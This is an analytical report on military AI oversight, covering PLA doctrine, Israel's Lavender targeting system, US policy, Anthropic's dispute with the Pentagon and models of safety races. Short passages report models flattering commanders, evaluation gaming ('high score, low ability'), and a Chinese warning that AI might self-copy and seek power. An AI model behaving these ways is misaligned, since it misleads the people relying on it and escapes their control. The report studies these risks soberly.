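No public record shows how long a PLA officer spends on a target or how often officers reject software recommendations. The best evidence on Chinese thinking is what the PLA publishes for its own members. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) collected more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026, then used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 on AI, command or party control.

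Lim searched the full text of these articles for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

That is a 3.4-fold increase, but PLA Daily also wrote much more about AI in general. The shares below follow from Lim's counts.

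| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| The same, as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| Link AI to data quality or training data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |
| The same, as a share of AI articles | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.3 times |

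Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, and the share of them affirming the commander's authority rose only slightly. Most of the increase in statements about commanders therefore came from the growth in AI coverage. Enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message about human command, but the figures are not evidence that the newspaper has become much more concerned about it.

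Lim acknowledges that keyword counts also have limits. They measure how often a phrase appears, so they treat a passing slogan the same as a careful argument. A phrase like "human-in-the-loop" could also come from an article about American doctrine. Still, the articles consistently state that AI may process information and draft options, but only a human commander can bear responsibility for a war. They also allow commanders to give machines limited autonomy, as long as the commanders can still intervene.

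PLA Daily is the Central Military Commission's newspaper, so these articles show the PLA's official position, but not whether a commander in an exercise has the time and information to overrule the software.

Articles about data were rarer, but their number grew faster. Lim found about 340 that linked AI to data quality, sampling or similar problems, including 71 from the first half of 2026. The articles warn, for instance, that skewed training data could make a program direct fire at secondary targets. They also describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a program does well in an evaluation because its training and test data were too narrow. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared 24 times between January and June 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Terms for false or concealed reporting appeared in 50 to 70 articles a year.

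### Fear and false reports

Lim argues that fear inside the PLA could corrupt the information its AI depends on. Officers who have seen Xi purge their superiors have a reason to report good news, even when it is false. Decision support systems may take in such reports on readiness, logistics and personnel, and their output would then contain the same falsehoods but look precise.

Suppose a brigade reports that 90% of its vehicles work when only 60% do. Planning software that compares brigades would rank it too highly. The commander would still make the final decision but, without independent information, would have no reason to doubt the ranking. Target recognition is less vulnerable to false reports because it relies mainly on sensor data, such as sonar recordings.

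The Central Military Commission evidently worries about false reports. Disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". But there is no public evidence that such reports have entered a PLA AI system. Outsiders don't know which records PLA developers use, so Lim goes beyond the evidence in writing that every fabricated exercise result becomes training data.

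More than a hundred articles in the collection discuss AI and data integrity together, but none connects political pressure on officers with bad data for AI. Lim tried several sets of search terms and found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws. PLA specialists may have missed the connection, or they may see it but be unable to publish it. The second explanation is plausible because an author would have to blame a campaign led by the commission's chairman. Lim points out that the PLA can't work on the problem in its press if authors can't name it there. Officers could still discuss it in classified reports.

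### Warnings about control and flattery

PLA Daily does print other worries about AI. On 21 January 2025, it carried a full-page article on war and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University wrote the article. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

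Rong and Hu write that AGI would be a much weaker deterrent without the authority to fire, but that granting it this authority would put human lives in the hands of machines. They also fear that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident, and they question whether people could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, but they don't describe what a commander would need to exercise that control. Their article is an exception to Wang and colleagues' finding that PLA writers say little about AI escaping human control.

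The June 2026 warning about models that flatter their users concerns systems the PLA could have now. According to Liu, the article called this tendency a "severe threat" and traced it to how developers train models and to user feedback. It mentioned command, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk. A flattering model is dangerous for human control because a commander may mistake its agreement for an independent check of a plan.

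Chinese analysts are also divided over speed. Yuan (2026) reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that they count shorter decision times among AI's benefits because forces can respond faster. They also warn that shorter decision times, along with thin or biased data, could make a crisis less stable. Giving commanders more time to check would mean losing some of the benefit of speed.

### Does Beijing want AI to make up for weak officers?

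In *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may therefore turn to decision support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. If they are right, statements about the commander's final authority would be a poor guide to how the PLA intends to use AI.

Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily. From the first years of the AI boom, writers who discussed who should decide consistently favored the commander. They defended human command mainly on operational grounds, with battlefield language outnumbering language about party control by more than 20 to one. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing the judgment of weakened commanders, someone is imposing this on the PLA against its stated position.

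That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so its articles also state the leadership's position. A leader who wanted software to guide unreliable officers would have little reason to say so in a newspaper they read.

The two accounts can also be reconciled, because AI could compensate for weak officers without taking away their authority. Software could propose three plans and recommend one, and an inexperienced commander could sign it and remain fully responsible. But that commander would be less able than an experienced one to notice if all three plans rested on a false assumption. AI could therefore take over much of the judgment while what the articles say about final authority remained formally true.

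The claim about leaders' motives is an inference, because procurement notices show that units want decision support but seldom give a reason. American and Israeli officers want similar tools, so demand for them can be explained without assuming that officers are weak. The warnings about flattery and bad data show that at least some PLA writers doubt that software could make up for a poor commander. Exercise rules would be better evidence than these sources, particularly if they stated when a commander may depart from the software's recommendation and whether the commander must justify doing so.

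### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed public account of people approving AI-generated targets comes from Israel. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about AI targeting in the war in Gaza. The Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack, and the Lavender system proposes people.

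Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain that the software starts with a few confirmed militants and looks for people with similar data, such as phone contacts and movements. Users then set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

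The score therefore measures resemblance to known militants, and civilians can resemble them too. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Abraham reports that the army then approved general use of Lavender's lists, and that officers had to treat its output almost as orders. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

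Checking that the target was male would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. It would miss most of the other known errors, because a male police officer or a man with a militant's name would pass. The officer doing the check had the program's output and almost nothing independent to compare it with.

If 10% of the 37,000 were mistakes, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That would be about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a program can wrongly mark a very small share of civilians and still endanger thousands. The number could be higher, because the 90% accuracy figure applied to the list when it was sampled. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the error rate should rise. These figures cover people Lavender marked,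 whether or not the army attacked them.

Whoever set the threshold for adding people to the target list had more influence over who died than the officers who approved targets one at a time, because one change to the threshold could add thousands of names. A rule that a human must approve every strike doesn't cover the choice of threshold.

Some of the officers defended the system. One thought verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time during a war. Another trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The second view is a serious argument for using software to check people's decisions, since grief and anger also cause wrong attacks, but it doesn't justify removing human checks on the software.

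Stopping an attack was also difficult. A separate system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. According to Abraham's sources, the bomb sometimes hit after the man had left, because nobody had checked in real time that he was still there.

### The army's denial and later evidence

Israel's army, the IDF, denied in a statement to the Guardian that it uses an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people whom forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

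The first part of the denial conflicts with an Israeli officer's words. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an army AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The second part of the denial may well be true, but a directive requiring independent checks doesn't show that analysts carried them out.

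A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people. It confirmed that Lavender scores people and reported a wider range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any confirmation, and another source said it was sometimes enough that the target was male.

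The Post and +972 accounts agree that checking became much less thorough, but they may share sources and so may not be fully independent. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer, which makes it weak evidence of the average, and practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

Early in the Gaza war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the Israeli army's target centre. Spending five hours on each of the 37,000 people listed would have taken them 185,000 hours, or about 77 eight-hour shifts each. At 20 seconds per person, one soldier could get through the list in about 206 hours, or 26 shifts. *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, in The Conversation, reports that an Israeli intelligence officer called it "not feasible at all" to have a human review every target. Such review was infeasible at the pace the army wanted. *Israel's leaders vowed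 to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical essay, cites the army's statement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days.

Gospel was built to produce targets quickly. A former chief of staff said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who led the intelligence unit behind these systems, had described people as a "human bottleneck" in a book he published under a pen name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that such tools could be a useful starting point if the army had enough analysts to investigate each suggestion. Without more people to check the suggestions, a faster search only moves the bottleneck to the final approval.

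Senior commanders had even less information. The Post's sources said that reports to them didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander could mistake an algorithm's prediction for confirmation from a human source.

Some of the supporting calculations were also crude. One unit estimated the occupancy of buildings in an area by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of residents. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. This method missed people whose phones had dead batteries and children without phones. In a district of 1,000 people, 200 active phones would give 20% and a green light, but if another 200 people had dead batteries, the true figure would be 40%. The army told the Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate.

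In *‘NAZA’* (September 2026), Abraham and Szor describe their documentary of the same name, which is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One officer said that in hundreds of cases he knew families were at home, because he could hear conversations, television or a crying baby, and he approved the bombings anyway. He had the independent information that the 20-second check lacked. If his account is accurate, better human control over the software would not have saved those families, because the attacks were intended. The conditions of control help people catch a machine's mistakes, but they don't prevent people from ordering or approving an unlawful attack.

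The IDF rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify the anonymous witnesses' identities or roles. In a longer rebuttal three weeks later, reported in Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026), it denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes. The witnesses' anonymity weakens their claims, but Israeli soldiers can face prosecution for describing military technology without permission. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. Releasing logs of how long each approval took and how many targets officers rejected would settle much of the dispute without revealing intelligence sources.

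### Why American policy asks for judgment

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a human in the loop, partly for practical reasons. A rule that a person must approve each target would forbid the automatic mode of air defence weapons like the Phalanx gun. It would also make weapons depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

A better argument is that a person can exercise more judgment before an attack than during it. For example, a commander might study an area of sea, confirm that no merchant ships are there, and let a weapon search it for one hour for one type of warship. The commander is out of the loop when the weapon picks a target, but has still thought about the attack more carefully than an officer who approves a name every 20 seconds. The accounts of Lavender show that having a human in the loop does not guarantee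 careful judgment.

The directive's word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so outsiders who think officials have chosen badly can't point to a number the officials ignored. The directive also doesn't cover decision support software, where the main danger is hurried approval. Pentagon policy did require people to select all targets in the war with Iran, but that rule alone gave them no reason to look at a recent picture of the school in Minab.

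Israel's pre-war rule was more concrete. It required a person to have two pieces of human intelligence for each Lavender prediction before approving a target, and an auditor could have checked the files for both pieces. The rule was also easy to weaken, because the army only had to lower the required number from two to one.

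## Who can inspect and correct the military

Journalists revealed that the Israeli army had relaxed its rule for checking Lavender's predictions. An outsider who wanted to prevent or reverse such a decision would need one or more of four powers. The first is the power to see records, including secret ones, such as test reports, software logs and strike videos. The second is the power to publish, so that other people can judge what the records contain. The third is the power to stop a programme through a court order, a refused approval or a budget cut. The fourth is the power to dismiss, fine or prosecute those responsible.

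An oversight body with only one power seldom achieves much. An auditor who finds terrible test results but can neither publish them nor stop the weapon has to rely on whoever receives the audit being willing to act.

### Party supervision in the PLA

The Central Military Commission both runs and supervises China's weapons programmes. Its Equipment Development Department manages purchases, its discipline inspectors investigate officers, and its Audit Office examines spending. In larger PLA units, a party committee makes the main decisions and a political commissar shares responsibility with the commander. All of these bodies and officers answer to the commission, so none is outside the chain of command.

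Inspectors can obtain records and end careers, but public accounts of their work are about loyalty, bribes and misspent money. No known account describes an inspector checking how often a program makes errors, such as mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher. The PLA's testers and the representatives who accept equipment from factories are responsible for those checks.

Corruption checks can make weapons safer. If a manufacturer bribes an officer to pass a faulty drone, an inspector may catch both of them. But honest engineers can build a program that fails in fog, and an inspector looking for bribes won't find that fault.

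The best-known procurement investigation became public in July 2023, when the Equipment Development Department invited tips about corruption going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period before becoming defence minister. The Party expelled him in June 2024 for bribery. In the official announcement, it accused him of corrupting the equipment sector but did not name any weapon that had failed as a result.

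### The commission since January 2026

On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang had also run weapons procurement before Li.

China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state commission on 28 August, leaving two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Party announced their expulsion on 21 September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists findings against them that include forming cliques, disloyalty to the Party, and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. The list also includes the broad charge of "dereliction of duties", but the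 announcement mentions no unsafe weapon or faked test. Military prosecutors were to take over the criminal cases.

In late October, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee confirmed the purges and promoted the remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that he and Xi were still the commission's only members. Zhang Shengmin spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field, so the body at the top of China's weapons programmes has an expert on corruption but nobody with a background in operations or testing.

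The reasons for the purge are uncertain. Lim cites analysts who think Zhang Youxia and Liu clashed with Xi over how quickly the PLA could modernize. If the analysts are right, other officers may conclude that objecting to a deadline on technical grounds can look like disloyalty.

Vacancies lower down could also weaken supervision. By one estimate that Lim cites, barely a fifth of key posts have permanent holders, and acting officers fill nearly half. Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that newly promoted generals had taken over some key commands by August. An acting officer who hopes for confirmation has little reason to halt a programme the leadership wants, though this is a guess about incentives. No public evidence shows that the vacancies have loosened the testing of any AI system.

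### How far China's civilian AI rules reach

China's civilian internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, takes seriously the risk of losing control of AI. In its 2024 safety framework, it warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Guidelines from May 2026 cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

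These requirements would suit a PLA command system, but no published rule is known to give the regulator authority over one. Several laws suggest that it has none. Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law has the Central Military Commission "formulate separately" the measures that protect military data. The Cybersecurity Law has a similar clause for military networks, and the Audit Law has one for audits of the armed forces. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that runs a public chatbot must follow them, but a PLA unit that runs the same model on its own servers does not have to.

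Such exemptions are common. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Civilian rules may still make military AI somewhat safer, because the PLA buys from companies that have to follow those rules in their civilian work.

### Congress, inspectors and reporters

The US Congress has more power over the US armed forces than any outsider has over the PLA. Its committees can demand secret records, hold public hearings and refuse to fund a weapon, but individual members can do little more than make requests.

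In a letter published on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how a revised Directive 3000.09 would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow a wrong recommendation from decision support software (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He was concerned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would expel American forces. He set a deadline of 26 June, but a lone senator can't compel an answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the president's party controlled those committees in 2026.

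The Pentagon's test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July, according to a second letter, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. The latest report was only four months old. The members of the armed services committees who signed the letter asked why the reports had been removed. The law they quote requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version but doesn't mention a website, so the Pentagon may have complied with the law while making public scrutiny harder.

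The lawmakers relied heavily on GAO's audit of cuts to the test office. Congress had responded to the cuts with a law requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office. It had also required an analysis of the cuts, which the Pentagon had not delivered as of May 2026. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the faster purchasing route were on the office's oversight list in February.

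The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill Coons and Reed introduced in June, would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer relax those parts unilaterally. It would require realistic testing of covered systems however the Pentagon bought them. It would also prohibit using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, for most warrantless monitoring of people in the United States, or for lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Congress would receive an annual report until 2037.

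In other ways, the bill is looser than the directive. The directive currently requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon at each stage. The bill would give both reviews to a single under secretary, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. An approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. A drone whose software changed every two weeks would go through about 78 versions in that time, although the bill calls for tests after changes. It is unclear whether the bill would cover Maven, because it regulates "artificial intelligence capabilities" but exempts systems that are not weapons.

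The bill would let the secretary exempt an unsupervised weapon from its requirements after finding it safer than supervised alternatives, but any congressional defence committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. A court might not enforce the objection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 against vetoes by a single part of Congress.

Both sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the Senate. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it, although members could add its text to another bill. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel has approved some rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's vote alone doesn't make them law.

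The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records and publish findings but can't stop a program. The defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations but must tell Congress. President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies in January 2025. Reporters have no right to see secret records, and in October 2025 most large news organizations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions. Even so, nearly everything the public knows about AI's role in the Minab strike comes from reporters.

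### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that builds a model knows a lot about how the model fails, so it might notice a dangerous use before an auditor does. The dispute over Anthropic's model Claude tested whether a supplier can act as a check on the military.

Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Monitoring software in the military version scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

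Anthropic had almost no power to inspect records. It could publish its opinions and refuse to sign a contract. In late 2025, the Pentagon demanded terms that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

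The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its software during a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model, and to an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software, while Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

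Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then, the government had largely dropped the claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also noted that officials had kept negotiating for a contract after declaring the company a risk.

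On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion order by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority read a broader 2018 law as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for sabotage and deception, not for a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

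The majority's reading could apply to any AI supplier that updates its models. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability makes a model a risk, a supplier that openly describes its model's failures gives the Pentagon evidence to use against the supplier.

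On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion order remains in force. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

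Anthropic refused to supply Claude on terms it thought unsafe, but the Pentagon could still use other models for the same tasks. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. Suppliers could have more influence if they all refused the same use, but this would also strengthen the Pentagon's objection, because voters can't remove the heads of AI companies.

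### Israel, Britain, Russia and Ukraine

| State | See records | Publish | Stop a programme | Punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | State Comptroller, closed parliamentary committees | Comptroller and journalists, subject to military censorship | Government, parliament and Supreme Court | Military prosecutors and courts |
| Britain | National Audit Office and, less fully, parliamentary committees | Auditors, committees, coroners and journalists | Ministers, Parliament and courts | Military and civilian courts |
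| Russia | Security services and the president's staff | Almost nobody independently | The president | Courts, often for corruption |
| Ukraine | Parliament, auditors and anti-corruption investigators | Journalists and investigators, within wartime limits | Government and parliament | Courts, including an anti-corruption court |

Bodies with the legal power to inspect the military have not necessarily used it on AI. A committee of Britain's House of Lords published a long report on AI in weapons in December 2023, but the government did not have to follow its recommendations. In Israel, most of what is public about Lavender comes from soldiers and journalists rather than from a court or the comptroller.

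Since 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the state considers false information about the army. Russia still prosecutes defence officials for corruption, as China does. Ukraine's investigators are much more independent, and in August 2025 they exposed a scheme to overcharge for drones. But they were also checking prices rather than how often the drones hit the wrong target.

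### What happens after a suspected AI error

To find out whether software contributed to a wrong attack, investigators need the exact version that was running, the data it received, what appeared on the operator's screen and what the operator did next. If a unit has since loaded a new version and kept no logs, even an honest inquiry may fail. Outsiders rarely get any of this evidence.

The US armed forces investigated the Minab strike themselves and have not published the findings. The UN mission could publish its conclusions but could not compel the Pentagon to hand over records.

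Britain and the United States were more open about the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003. Britain published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The contributing factors it listed included the missile system's criteria for classifying targets, the crew's training and the rules for opening fire. A Pentagon advisory board published a summary of its own study in 2005. Both documents left out technical details that an enemy could use, but other armed forces could still learn from them.

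China has not published a comparable inquiry into an AI error, and outsiders don't know of any such error. A 2003 submarine accident that killed 70 Chinese sailors gives some idea of what Beijing might disclose. State media announced the deaths, and the leadership dismissed the navy's commander and its political commissar. But China did not publish a full technical account, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the fault.

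The Israeli army investigates its own suspected violations in Gaza and can refer them to military prosecutors. It has not published a finding on whether a Lavender error led to any particular strike. Civilians injured by Russia's V2U drone, and the families of those killed, are even less likely to get an explanation. Ukrainian investigators can examine the wreckage, but the orders and mission data are in Russia.

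### Whether scrutiny makes a military safer

In the available cases, scrutiny by legislators, courts and reporters has often come too late or had no effect. Israel had a free press and an independent Supreme Court when its army approved general use of Lavender's lists, and the public read about it months later. Auditors and legislators objected to the cuts at the Pentagon's test office, but the Pentagon has reversed only part of them. No armed force publishes its error rates, so nobody can compare them to test the common argument that democracies will use military AI more safely because of this scrutiny.

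The best evidence for the argument comes from an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which involved no known AI error. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until The New York Times published an investigation, then admitted the mistake within days. It punished nobody, but the next year it adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm, with specialist staff to carry it out. Chinese reporters probably could not force a similar change in the PLA.

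By the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut most of that staff. Public pressure had helped create the safeguard but didn't protect it once attention moved on and the leadership changed. Laws offer only partial protection against such cuts. The test office exists by law, but Hegseth could still remove most of its staff with a memorandum.

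## How secrecy about safety affects the risk of accident and war

Military secrecy hides information from rival armed forces as well as from legislators and reporters. A rival's planners have to guess whether a new drone works, how carefully it was tested, and what it does when it fails. Wrong guesses could cause accidents or war in several ways. Each side might skip tests because it assumes the other is skipping them. A government might mistake a malfunction for an attack. Software might misread a rival's signal, or detect one where there is none. Armed forces might also repeat one another's mistakes because nobody published them. None of these is known to have happened between rival states with modern machine learning, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, simulations and older technology.

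### Two states that would both rather test

In a hypothetical case, two rivals are each about to field a drone swarm. Each can spend a year testing its swarm fully or rush it into service, and neither can see what the other is doing. The table uses invented numbers to show what one rival gains, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test fully | 4 | 0 |
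| Rush | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both test, because each gets a reliable swarm and neither falls behind. If only one tests, the state that rushes gets a less reliable swarm a year earlier, and the other faces it for that year without one.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival tests:

Expected gain from testing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Expected gain from rushing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Testing is at least as good as rushing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or when *p* is at least two thirds. If the other state is equally likely to test or rush, testing yields 2 on average and rushing yields 2.5. Two states may therefore both rush and get 2 each, even though both would prefer that they both test carefully and get 4 each.

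Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but who are each tempted to chase a hare instead. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, uses the stag hunt to represent the adoption of safe practices.

Secrecy matters in this game because it keeps *p*, the estimated chance of sound testing, from rising. In the earlier calculation about a secretive military, silence leaves *p* near one half, and the rival rushes. A report of a successful test raises *p* to 83%, which is enough to make the rival test too. But if officials publish good news almost as readily when their testing is poor, the report raises *p* to only 56%, and the rival still rushes.

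Each side must trust the other to test. Even if a Chinese planner knows that the Pentagon would prefer to test, the planner must also consider whether the Pentagon expects the PLA to test. If it doesn't, the Pentagon will rush, and the PLA's best reply is to rush as well. Faster testing would make this less likely. If it raised the lone tester's gain from 0 to 1, the required *p* would fall from two thirds to one half.

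Suppose a head start were worth more because the first swarm could decide a war, so that the lone rusher gets 5 instead of 3. Rushing then has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from testing. Even a state that is certain its rival will test does better by rushing, with 5 against 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and information alone no longer helps. The two states would need an agreement that made rushing less attractive, and a way to check that both were keeping it. If the lone rusher gets 3.5, testing is at least as good as rushing only when a state is at least 80% sure that its rival will test. If the lone rusher gets 4, the state needs to be certain.

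Which version fits military AI depends on how long a lead lasts. In Ukraine, each side copies the other's hardware or finds a countermeasure within weeks, so rushing a small drone into service rarely brings a lasting advantage. Officials may still think a lead is very valuable. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treated moving too slowly as the greater risk, which makes most sense if they do.

Examples of the suspicion that drives this game are easy to find. In 2020, Kania warned that the PLA could rush to deploy unsafe or untested weapons to gain a technological advantage, and noted that it had released no policy describing how it tested them. China announced its testing regulations two years later. The worry was reasonable at the time, but it rested partly on the lack of published information, and an American official could have taken it as a reason to hurry. There is no public evidence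 that any state has skipped a test of an AI system because it believed a rival had done so.

### Does it help to know how advanced a rival is?

The best-known formal work on such races is about a different kind of information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build a very powerful AI, on these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
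- Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, always wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone gets 0.
- A successful winner gets 1, and each loser gets 1 − e, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

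A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. Real armed forces know a fair amount about their own programmes, so the more useful comparison is between the last two rows. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever its rival is close behind. Openness is more dangerous than private knowledge if skill matters a lot and enmity is high, but it can be safer when both are lower.

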